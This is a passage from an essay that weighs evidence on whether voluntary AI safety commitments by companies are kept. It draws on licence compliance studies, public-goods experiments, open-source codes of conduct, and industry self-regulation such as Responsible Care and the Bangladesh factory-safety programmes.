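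Having lawyers does not seem to help much with such paperwork. Jewitt and colleagues looked separately at 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice. Otherwise, these studies show little about large companies, because most count a student's abandoned project the same as a product with millions of users. They also cover only what is public, so they miss any company that copies code into a secret program or uses a model on its own servers for something the license forbids.

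### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

A few licenses restrict how people may use software as well as how they may share it. The best known dates from 2002, when Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, added a line to his code's license partly as a joke: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He did not define either word. The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, is more specific. It forbids uses that violate human rights and draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

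Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) forbid certain uses of a model, such as harassment or spreading malware, and usually require anyone who passes on the model to impose the same restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under one in 2022. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 projects and models had responsible AI licenses (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*). By 2025, such licenses covered 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*). Models with these licenses also make up a growing share of downloads (*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025)).

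Meta's Llama license was among the most widely used. The version for Llama 2, released in July 2023, let most companies use the model commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for separate permission. Its acceptable use policy banned military uses, weapons development and harassment, among other things. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the license, and the user then had to stop using the model and delete it.

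On paper, these licenses come closer to being enforceable than most AI safety promises because the owner can go to court, but the owner will seldom discover a breach. A scanner can find a model inside a program, but it cannot tell whether someone is using that program to harass people. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether people obey these restrictions were "severely lacking". The studies of lost license terms do not show how often people break the restrictions, because they measure only whether the text was passed on.

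*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed these licenses, already discusses the difficulty of enforcing them. In its example, a large corporation misuses a system published by an independent developer, who could hardly afford to sue. The paper suggests that enforcement would be easier for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because it could cut off the user's access.

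### Attempts to enforce a use restriction

There are almost no known attempts to enforce these clauses, and no reported court judgment appears to have upheld one against a harmful use. Nobody seems to have sued over Crockford's line about evil. He used to tell audiences that IBM had asked to be excused from it, and that he had given IBM and its "minions" permission to do evil. Cautious organizations took the clause seriously. Google's code-hosting site turned away a project containing it in 2009, and the Apache Software Foundation stopped its projects from using such code in 2016. This suggests that some institutions follow even a vague rule that nobody is likely to enforce, though complying was easy for them because they could use other code.

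In August 2018 the maintainers of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, changed its license to bar companies that worked with the US immigration agency ICE. Other developers objected, and the maintainers reversed the change within days, before anyone could test the ban.

In March 2023, after someone leaked its first Llama model, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that helped people download it. Meta had released the model only to approved researchers, and the notices concerned access to it rather than harm. Copies continued to circulate despite the notices.

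The clearest dispute over a forbidden use came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorized and broke its policy. It did not announce a lawsuit and had no practical way to take back a model people had already downloaded.

Companies that keep their models on their own servers do enforce their rules. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules did not allow political campaigning. OpenAI only had to close an account, without going to court or finding the developer's copy of the model. Control over access is therefore a much stronger way to enforce rules than a license, but AI companies have this control over their users, and the public has nothing similar over the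 companies.

### What happens when someone asks

If most violations are mistakes, many should disappear once somebody points them out. Three groups of researchers reported licensing problems to developers and recorded the results. *LiResolver* (2023) reported license conflicts within popular projects. *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (2023) reported projects with no license, unannounced license changes and wholesale copies of other projects. Wang and colleagues reported license conflicts involving AI models and datasets.

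| Study | Problems reported | Answered | Developer agreed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiResolver* | 50 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* | 392 | 83 | 68 | 39 |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 |

Developers had fixed 53 of the 502 problems, about 11%, by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Most never answered. About three quarters of those who did agreed that there was a problem, which suggests that ignorance and neglect are more common than open defiance. One developer thanked the researchers for the warning and added the missing licenses. But developers who knew they were violating a license may have been less likely to answer, and some projects may have had nobody left to reply.

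Some of the developers who disagreed may have been right. One said that the MIT and Apache licenses were similar and therefore compatible. *LiResolver* treats this as a misunderstanding, but many lawyers would agree with the developer as long as the project kept the required notices. Other developers found a correction impractical, because changing a large project's license can require every contributor's consent.

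The router and camera manufacturers ignored researchers, who had no right to sue, but might have answered a letter from the programmers who owned the copyright in the code. Harald Welte's gpl-violations.org counted the cases it finished but not the companies that ignored it, so its total does not give a success rate.

Compliance probably also depends on how much work and risk it involves. Many of the problems that developers fixed needed only a new file or a different label. A device manufacturer may have to assemble years of source code. The researchers who contacted these manufacturers suggested that some also feared exposing security flaws or breaking agreements with other suppliers.

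Unlike a programmer who copied a snippet of code, AI companies can seldom claim ignorance of their safety promises, because they wrote them. A public reminder could still work when a company has neglected something easy, such as publishing a safety report its staff have already written. There is much less reason to expect one to work when keeping the promise would mean delaying a valuable model.

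## Experiments on rules that carry no penalty

Experimenters can measure how much a rule changes behavior by giving it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Counting license violations does not measure this, because we don't know what the same programmers would have done without the license.

### A code of ethics for programmers

The experiment closest to the AI companies' promises used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but it has no power over the many programmers who never joined. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading it matters in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

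In one experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer with a deadline could either stay late at work or copy the code to a personal hard drive and finish at home.

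The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. But with only about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could reliably have detected only an effect large enough to change the answers of roughly a quarter of the participants. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of the others, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal. It also recorded only what participants said they would do.

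Earlier experiments on codes of ethics have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

Murphy-Hill asked afterwards what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior (NC State, 2018). One possible answer came from a dilemma based on Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, but some of the other students would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this comparison was not a true experiment. Still, a vivid example of what happened to a company that cheated may influence engineers more than a list of principles.

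### Paying to punish

Economists study cooperation with public-goods games, in which people decide what to do with real money, because people lose nothing by giving virtuous answers on a questionnaire.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), each of four players received 20 tokens and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, including the one who had contributed it. Each player ended with 20 tokens if everyone kept everything, and with 32 if everyone contributed everything. But a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended with 44, and the others with 24. Whatever the others did, a player lost 0.6 tokens on every token contributed.

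AI companies face a similar problem when one of them pays for a safeguard that protects the reputation of the whole industry.

The 112 students in the experiment played ten rounds of this game and another ten in which they could also punish one another. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend one token to cut someone's earnings by 10%, and larger cuts cost progressively more. Punishers gained no money from this, so a purely selfish player would not do it.

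Many players punished others anyway, mostly those who had contributed less than the rest. When the same four people stayed together, they contributed 7.5 tokens on average if they could not punish and 17 if they could. In the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. When the computer formed new groups every round, allowing punishment raised the average from 3.7 tokens to 11.5.

Some groups played the ten rounds without punishment first. Their contributions jumped in the first round in which they could punish each other, before anyone had done so. This is good evidence that a rule someone can enforce affects behavior differently from a rule nobody can enforce, even before the first penalty. But these players soon saw real punishments. Fehr and Gächter did not test what happens when people hold the power to punish for years and rarely use it, as copyright owners do with open-source licenses.

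A player who is angry at a free rider but can't punish them can only stop contributing too, which also hurts everyone still cooperating. The signatories of the White House Accord are in the same position.

The finding that punishment raises contributions has held up on a much larger scale. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 7,100 people who played the game under 360 sets of conditions, which varied 14 features such as group size and whether players could talk. In the second wave, whose conditions were registered in advance, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of what players had.

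Punishment did not always make the groups better off, since it costs both the punisher and the punished money. In that wave, it reduced a group's overall success by 44% under the worst conditions and raised it by 29% under the best. The most useful single feature for predicting the result was whether players could communicate. So AI companies "policing each other", as Trump put it, would not necessarily leave the companies or the public better off.

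### Stated obligations and how they fade

Unlike Fehr and Gächter, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) told players how much they ought to contribute. In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, 108 Italian students played a public-goods game once, in groups of six, with 20 tokens each. The sessions differed only in the minimum contribution the instructions required, which was 0, 4 or 16 tokens, and players were free to give less.

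Audits gave players only a weak financial reason to meet the minimum. Each player had a 1 in 12 chance of an audit, which carried a penalty of 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and an equal reward for every token above it. With a 16-token minimum, a player who contributed nothing could expect to lose 1.6 tokens to audits but save 11.2. A selfish player would have contributed nothing in any session.

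| Required minimum | Average contribution | What players expected others to give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 tokens | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 16 tokens | 15.1 | 14.7 |

The high minimum nearly doubled contributions. The low one made no significant difference, probably because most people would have given more than 4 tokens anyway. The high minimum worked partly because it led players to expect that others would contribute. It also changed how much players were willing to give. When Galbiati and Vertova asked them what they would give for each possible level of contributions by the rest of the group, they named larger amounts when the minimum was higher.

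The improvement does not last when people play repeatedly. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) found that a stated minimum affected how fast contributions declined but did not stop the decline. An unexpected increase in the minimum revived contributions for a while. AI companies' new pledges in 2023, 2024 and 2026 might have had a similar effect, though that is only a guess.

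*Asymmetric obligations* (Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2011) found an even sharper decline. In the experiment, 156 students played ten rounds in pairs, with 100 units each per round and a required minimum contribution of 80 or 20. In the first round, pairs with the high minimum contributed 150 units between them, and pairs with the low minimum contributed 106. Over all ten rounds the averages were 117 and 103, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

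By the last round, about half the players with a minimum of 80 were giving less than 20, compared with about 30% of the players whose minimum was 20. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that breaking a rule feels equally bad however large the breach. If so, people who break an ambitious rule have little reason to stop at a small breach, while people with a modest rule can keep a clear conscience by giving only a little. If companies behave similarly, a promise too ambitious to keep could do less good than a modest one.

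All these rules carried at least a small penalty. The evidence on rules with no penalty is inconsistent. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch cite earlier work by Galbiati and Vertova as showing that such rules are too weak to change behavior significantly. But in *How laws affect behavior* (2014), Galbiati and Vertova reported a sizeable effect without any incentives, and high, sustained contributions once they added weak ones. The 2014 paper probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement is awkward because it concerns the kind of rule that most resembles an AI company's voluntary commitment.

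### Choosing the rule

AI companies wrote or signed their promises themselves, whereas Galbiati and Vertova's students had no say in their rule. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested whether this difference matters. They put 102 Swiss students into groups of three, with 20 points each, to play a public-goods game once under each set of rules. The rule was to contribute everything, and the fine for contributing less was either 4 or 14 points. Before the fine, a player earned 10 points more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, so only the larger fine would deter a selfish player.

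The experimenters imposed the rule on 42 students, and the other 60 voted on it in their groups. With no rule and no vote, students contributed 30% of their points. The table shows their contributions in the other cases.

| Fine | Imposed by the experimenters | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The small fine had very little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but a large effect when the group chose it. Tyran and Feld had each student state a contribution for every possible result of the vote. Students who voted against the small fine contributed 68% if it passed and 23% if it failed, much the same as those who voted for it. This is evidence against the explanation that cooperative people vote for rules and would have contributed anyway. The vote changed what students expected of the others. They expected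 the other two players to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither supported the rule, and nearly everything if both did.

The sample was small, and the gap between 38% and 64% barely reached statistical significance. But Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma, with a better control for differences between players who vote differently. A computer sometimes overrode the players' vote, and the same rule produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had.

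This is the best experimental argument for voluntary pledges, because it suggests that companies might keep a weak rule they had agreed on together. But I expect the effect to be smaller for companies. Tyran and Feld's students voted anonymously, and those who voted for the rule agreed to be fined if they broke it. The Accord's signatories accepted no fine and gained publicity by signing beside the president, so a company's signature is weaker evidence that it intends to cooperate than a student's vote was.

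### When a small fine backfires

In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by a set time but paid nothing if late. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of up to ten shekels, or about $3, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. The other four were the control group. *daycare_fines*, a published version of the data, shows that late pickups at the six centers roughly doubled and did not fall when the centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

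The usual explanation is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting now felt that they were paying for the time. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues set out to test this explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a less psychological one. Parents had not known what the center might do to someone who was always late, and the fine showed them that the worst was $3.

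Both explanations could apply to California's SB 53, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A company that once had only a vague worry about the consequences of ignoring its safety policy can now put a dollar amount on part of the risk, and for a large company that amount is small.

Ten day-care centers in one city are limited evidence. Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a Nudge Is (Not) Enough*, found that financial incentives improved both punctuality in the field and cooperation in the laboratory. Their participants valued good behavior and believed others did too, but only a minority behaved well, so shared values alone were not enough. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that people did less to enforce a norm themselves when there was a mild legal penalty, but overall compliance still rose and enforcement cost less.

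### Seeing others break the rules

People also break rules more often when they see that others have got away with it. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) ran six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, they hung flyers on the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when the researchers had covered the walls in graffiti. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a €5 note visible inside. Graffiti on the mailbox raised the share of passers-by who stole the envelope from 13% to 27%.

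When the cyclists and passers-by saw evidence that people had ignored one rule, they became more likely to break a different one. A laboratory that visibly skips a safety report might therefore make its rivals take their own promises less seriously, including promises unrelated to safety reports.

In a later study in Munich, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) also found that disorder led to more rule-breaking. But when they varied how much people stood to gain, the effect appeared only when the stakes were low. Visible breaches may therefore encourage AI companies to neglect paperwork but have little influence on whether they delay a valuable model.

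### Reminders, signatures and oaths

For some years, the most encouraging evidence for rules without penalties came from research on honesty. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) paid students for each number puzzle they solved and let some of them report their own scores without showing their work. Of those, students who had first tried to recall ten books they had read reported solving 4.2 puzzles on average. Students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported 2.8, about the same as students who had no chance to cheat. In a second experiment, having students sign a statement that the test fell under their university's honor system also appeared to eliminate cheating, although the university had no such system.

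A large replication did not reproduce the Ten Commandments result. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined results from 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. People who had recalled the commandments reported solving an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles than those who had recalled books, a difference consistent with no effect. The laboratories did not repeat the honor-code experiment.

Another well-known study, by Shu and colleagues (2012), reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The evidence included forms on which customers of a car insurer had stated their mileage. In 2020 the original researchers and others published six new experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found no such effect. The next year, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal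 retracted the paper. The original claim was only about where people sign, so these findings leave open whether signing a promise does any good.

Newer evidence suggests that honesty oaths can raise compliance. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could evade tax for real money. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect. The benefit was modest and depended on the wording. Participants took the oath shortly before the temptation, whereas an AI company may face its hardest decision years after signing a pledge, under different executives.

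### From students to companies

Participants in these experiments had little to gain by breaking the rules. A student who ignored Tyran and Feld's rule gained about $4.50 before any fine. Most people will give up that much to feel decent, but it would be rash to infer that a company will give up a large share of its revenue.

Guilt may also work differently in a company. If Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch are right that people obey rules partly to avoid feeling bad, this motive matters only when the people making the decision would feel bad about breaking the rule. In a company, one team may run a safety test, another interpret it, and an executive who did neither approve the release. Each can feel that someone else was responsible for the breach. But some employees do feel personally bound by a promise, and they can object, resign or go to a regulator.

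A generous player in a public-goods game earns less than the others but still gets to play the next round, while a company that loses too much business to less careful rivals may not survive. Competition would therefore probably make good behavior fade faster among companies than it did among the students.

The anonymity of most of these games has the opposite effect. Tyran and Feld prevented students from building a reputation, to isolate the influence of the rule. AI companies make their promises in public, so they may keep them to protect their reputations even if no one feels morally bound by them.

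The students could ignore a minimum contribution, but they could not lower it between rounds and then comply with the new one. So we cannot learn from these games how long people would keep a rule they were free to rewrite.

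## The record of codes of conduct in industries and software projects

Software projects and chemical companies have lived with codes of conduct for years, while students in an experiment live with a rule for only an hour or two. Some of these codes began without penalties and added them later. The codes are the closest thing we have to a long trial of promises like those made by AI companies. But nobody assigned them at random, so the organizations that adopted them may have differed from the others from the start.

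### Who handles a complaint in a software project

The best-known code of conduct in open-source software is the Contributor Covenant, which Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2014, five years before the Hippocratic License. It bans harassment, insults and similar behavior, and a project adopts it by copying the text into a file.

The Contributor Covenant does not come with an enforcer. Its website asks each project to write its own instructions for reporting a problem, and suggests a set of escalating consequences that the project can adapt. The maintainers, who control what goes into the project's code, usually receive the complaints and decide them, and the Covenant calls for them to respond in proportion to the offense. Under the newest version, as copied into one project's *Code of Conduct*, moderators investigate every report, for instance by reading messages and interviewing witnesses.

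Some projects take this seriously. Django (2026), which makes a popular toolkit for building websites, rewrote its enforcement manual before it adopted the new version in April 2026. Most projects do much less. *Beyond Adoption* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found codes of conduct in 158,735 projects on GitHub, and more than three quarters of them had never revised theirs. About 68% gave an email address, though that doesn't prove anybody answers it, and most of the rest linked to another site, which may have had one.

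Maintainers rarely cite the codes in public. Li, Pandurangan and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Conduct Conversations in Open Source Software Projects on Github*, read 400 discussions that mentioned a code. After they excluded automated messages and irrelevant discussions, 214 remained, and in 36 of those (17%) somebody invoked the code to object to another person's behavior. Maintainers may also deal with complaints privately, where researchers cannot see them. One developer opposed writing a code because, in earlier projects, "not even one person bothered to read it". In the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics, even showing people the code made no detectable difference.

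Adopting a code does seem to affect who takes part. Sun and colleagues matched projects that adopted one with projects of similar age, programming language, popularity and recent growth that did not. The adopters then gained roughly 8% more new contributors over three months and 11% more over a year. They also lost slightly more existing contributors in the first three months. Newcomers may read a code as a sign that they are welcome, but a project that adopts one may also be trying to attract people in other ways.

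The comparison does not show whether people behaved better. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) comes closer by examining 124,757 conversations from 340 projects. Only 0.76% were toxic, and the rate was substantially higher in projects with fewer administrators and less backing from an organization. This correlation does not establish the cause, since good administrators might prevent abuse, or an unpleasant project might struggle to find administrators.

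### The Linux kernel's first bans

The developers of the Linux kernel are unusual in publishing what happens to complaints. They adopted a version of the Covenant in September 2018. Under their rules, complaints go to a committee of volunteers and a professional mediator. The committee tries persuasion first and then asks for a public apology. If that fails, it can recommend a ban of up to one development cycle, about nine or ten weeks. A separate technical board must approve the ban by a two-thirds vote, and committee members who also sit on the board cannot take part.

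The reports on the Linux kernel's *Code of Conduct* page add up to 29 complaints between September 2018 and March 2024, and the kernel's Code of Conduct committee banned nobody in that period. Many complaints came from people whose code a maintainer had rejected. Rejecting code is not a violation, and the committee dealt with most complaints by explaining the rules. In the following year it received 17 complaints, and two people had their participation restricted.

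Kent Overstreet, the lead developer of the Bcachefs file system, had sent another developer an abusive email. In November 2024, Linux's code of conduct committee decided to shut his changes out of the next version of Linux, according to Phoronix's *Linux CoC Announces Decision Following Recent Bcachefs Drama*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, carried out the decision. Leemhuis's *Linus Torvalds suspends Bcachefs developer for code-of-conduct violation* reports that Overstreet said he did not know what was going on with the committee. He had some reason to complain about the process, because developers proposed the Linux kernel's written rules on bans only that month.

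The penalty was effective because Torvalds could refuse Overstreet's work. In 2025, after more disputes, mostly over late changes, he removed Bcachefs from Linux, which he could do without a code of conduct.

Complaints then fell to three in each of the next two half-years, according to *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025* (Shuah, 2025) and *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025* (Shuah, 2026). The bans may have deterred people, but the numbers are too small to tell. The enforcers have also fallen behind on a promise of their own, because the rules call for a report every quarter and these two each covered six months.

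### When the complaint involves the leaders

Committees find it much harder to restrain the people who run a project. In November 2021 the Rust programming language's entire moderation team resigned "in protest of the Core Team placing themselves unaccountable to anyone but ...", as quoted in Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team*.

Levick and Bos (2021) gave the project's explanation in *Follow-up on the moderation issue*. The moderators and the core team normally reviewed complaints about team members together. This time the core team had an interest in the outcome, and nobody had written a procedure for that. The two groups argued for eight months. Levick and Bos did not reveal the complaint, to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot judge which side was right.

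Rust's leaders promised better procedures but were slow to introduce them. In May 2023 the project's temporary leadership group apologized for downgrading a conference talk after inviting the speaker to give the keynote. In *On the RustConf keynote* (2023), the Rust Project blamed the way the group made decisions and admitted that it had lacked clear rules. A permanent council replaced the group that year. As a last resort, either the council or the moderators can now dissolve both bodies at once, which gives each a reason to settle disputes.

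Similarly, nearly all the moderators of NixOS, a version of Linux, resigned in September 2025. They accused the elected steering committee of interfering with "team operation, membership and specific moderation decisions", according to Linuxiac's *NixOS Moderation Team Resigns in Protest of SC Interference*. In *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process*, a committee member describes months of work to create a replacement team.

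An AI company's safety staff are in much the same position when they object to a release that the chief executive wants. They can advise or leave, but the person they are trying to restrain controls their jobs.

### Responsible Care

The best-studied industry code is Responsible Care, which the main American association of chemical manufacturers created in 1989. A 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

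Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets, graded their own progress and submitted the results with the chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

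*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked. King and Lenox had data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 because American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

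A simple comparison of members with non-members would have made Responsible Care look worse than it was, because the members were dirtier to begin with. They were also larger, better known, and more often in the dirtier parts of the industry. Economists call this adverse selection. If joining requires little and makes a company look responsible, the companies that most need to look responsible have the strongest reason to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also lists moral hazard, where a company joins but does not make the effort, and free riding, where a company benefits from other companies' efforts.

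King and Lenox therefore compared how fast companies improved, taking into account their size, type of business and starting emissions. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but that test had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not help, and the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

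Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry did fall by nearly half. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

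Adverse selection could have affected the White House Accord too, because it cost almost nothing to sign.

### Adding outside auditors

From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system. Researchers have found that this had little effect, though it should have answered the main criticism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

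One likely reason is that the auditors mainly check whether a company has the right procedures, and a plant with excellent procedures for setting targets can still set easy ones. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it doesn't compare members with companies outside the program, so the figure doesn't show whether the program caused the fall.

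The evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management first published in 1996. Plants must pass regular outside audits to be certified. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities in 2005 and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law than similar uncertified ones. In a companion study, they found that certified plants also reduced their toxic emissions more.

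Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 does not limit pollution. The difference in results may be due to who gets certified. Plants choose whether to apply for ISO 14001, and those already cleaning up are more likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The chemical association required all its members to get certified, which makes Responsible Care the better test of how an audit affects a reluctant company.

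Audits can also become a ritual. For a 2007 study, Olivier Boiral interviewed people at nine certified Canadian organizations and found that many employees saw ISO 14001 as paperwork they rushed to finish before the auditor came.

The plants also choose and pay their auditors, which can make audits much less reliable, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. The law there required certain polluting plants to have yearly audits, and the plants normally hired the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditor by lottery, paid the fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant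 met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment shows that auditors report differently when the company they inspect is not their customer. Under both the White House Accord and the Illinois law, AI companies hire their own auditors. The experiment does not show that honest auditors are enough by themselves, because the audits were compulsory and a regulator could punish a plant that failed.

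### Two programs for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies responded with two rival safety programs. In May two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with mostly European brands. In July a group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

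The two programs treated factories similarly. Engineers inspected the buildings and listed the repairs, and a factory that refused to make them lost the business of every brand in the program. But only the Bangladesh Accord let anyone outside the industry act against a brand. Its brands promised to make their suppliers carry out repairs and to ensure the suppliers could afford them, and the unions could take a brand that broke this promise to binding arbitration. No union was a party to the Alliance, and none could bring a case against its members. The workers who sued over Walmart's supplier code had failed because Walmart had promised them nothing, whereas the Accord's brands made their promises to the unions.

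They used it twice, beginning arbitrations in 2016 against two brands that they alleged had not forced their suppliers to make repairs on time (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PCA allows complaints to proceed against 2 fashion brands*). IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* adds the charge that the brands had not ensured that factories had the money for repairs. The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018. The terms of the first settlement are secret. Under the second, the brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL.

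That is about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018 without deciding whether either brand had broken its promise. Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* notes that the tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, so customers could not punish them and other brands learned less from their example. The unions also depended on a law firm that worked for free. Still, LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) cites the unions' statement that the two settlements would ensure repairs at more than 200 factories.

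The Alliance had no arbitration but reported at least as much progress as the Bangladesh Accord. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it said that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs, that 428 factories had finished everything on their original lists, and that it had cut off 178. Around the same time, the Accord, which covered more than 1,600 factories, reported about 90%. Many factories in both programs had missed their original deadlines.

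These figures are weak evidence against arbitration. Each program counted its own repairs, and several hundred factories supplied brands in both, so pressure from one program could show up in the other's results. The Alliance's members also knew that journalists were comparing them with a rival that had accepted binding terms. Both programs probably got most of their results by threatening to stop buying from factories. Arbitration mattered when the reluctant party was a brand, because nobody could threaten a brand that way.

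Most AI safety promises are backed by neither pressure from customers nor the threat of arbitration. To add them, large customers could agree to drop any AI company that failed an independent audit, and a company could sign an agreement that let an outside body take it to arbitration.

### Which features went with better conduct

| Program | Who checked | What a participant could lose | What researchers or organizers found | Kind of evidence |
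|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The companies themselves | Membership, in theory | No benefit from membership | Comparison with non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Auditors hired by the companies | Certification | No average effect on emissions or accidents | Comparison with non-members over time |
| ISO 14001 | Auditors hired by the plants | Certification | Better legal compliance | Comparison that tries to correct for who applies |
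| Gujarat's reformed audits | Auditors assigned by lottery | Permission to operate, or money | Less pollution | Randomized experiment |
| Bangladesh's two programs | Engineers working for the programs | A factory's orders | Around 90% of repairs done | The programs' own counts |

The programs with the clearest improvements had inspectors who checked physical conditions, such as emissions or cracked columns, and someone outside the plant or factory who could penalize it for what they found. An outside auditor alone was not enough. Only the Gujarat result comes from random assignment, and even there the researchers changed the auditor's selection, pay and supervision together. The other results are correlations, and the Bangladesh programs have no untreated factories to compare with.

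In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King similarly thinks that effective programs rely on the coercive power of activist groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

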